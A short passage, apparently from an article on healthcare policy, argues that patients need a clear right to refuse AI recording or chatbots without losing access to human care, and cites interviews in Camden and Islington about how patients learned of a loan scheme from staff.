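A clearer right to refuse would also help. Under California's vetoed bill, patients who refused to let AI record their sessions would have kept their right to care. A similar rule for chatbots would let patients decline one without losing their place in the queue for human care. It might also reassure patients like those in East London who feared that if they accepted one digital service, they would lose the right to refuse the next.

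All 12 people interviewed in Camden and Islington first heard of the loan scheme from a member of staff who already worked with them, and five said the recommendation made them more willing to try it. A patient whose only contact with the service was a chatbot would have no key worker to refer her to such a scheme.
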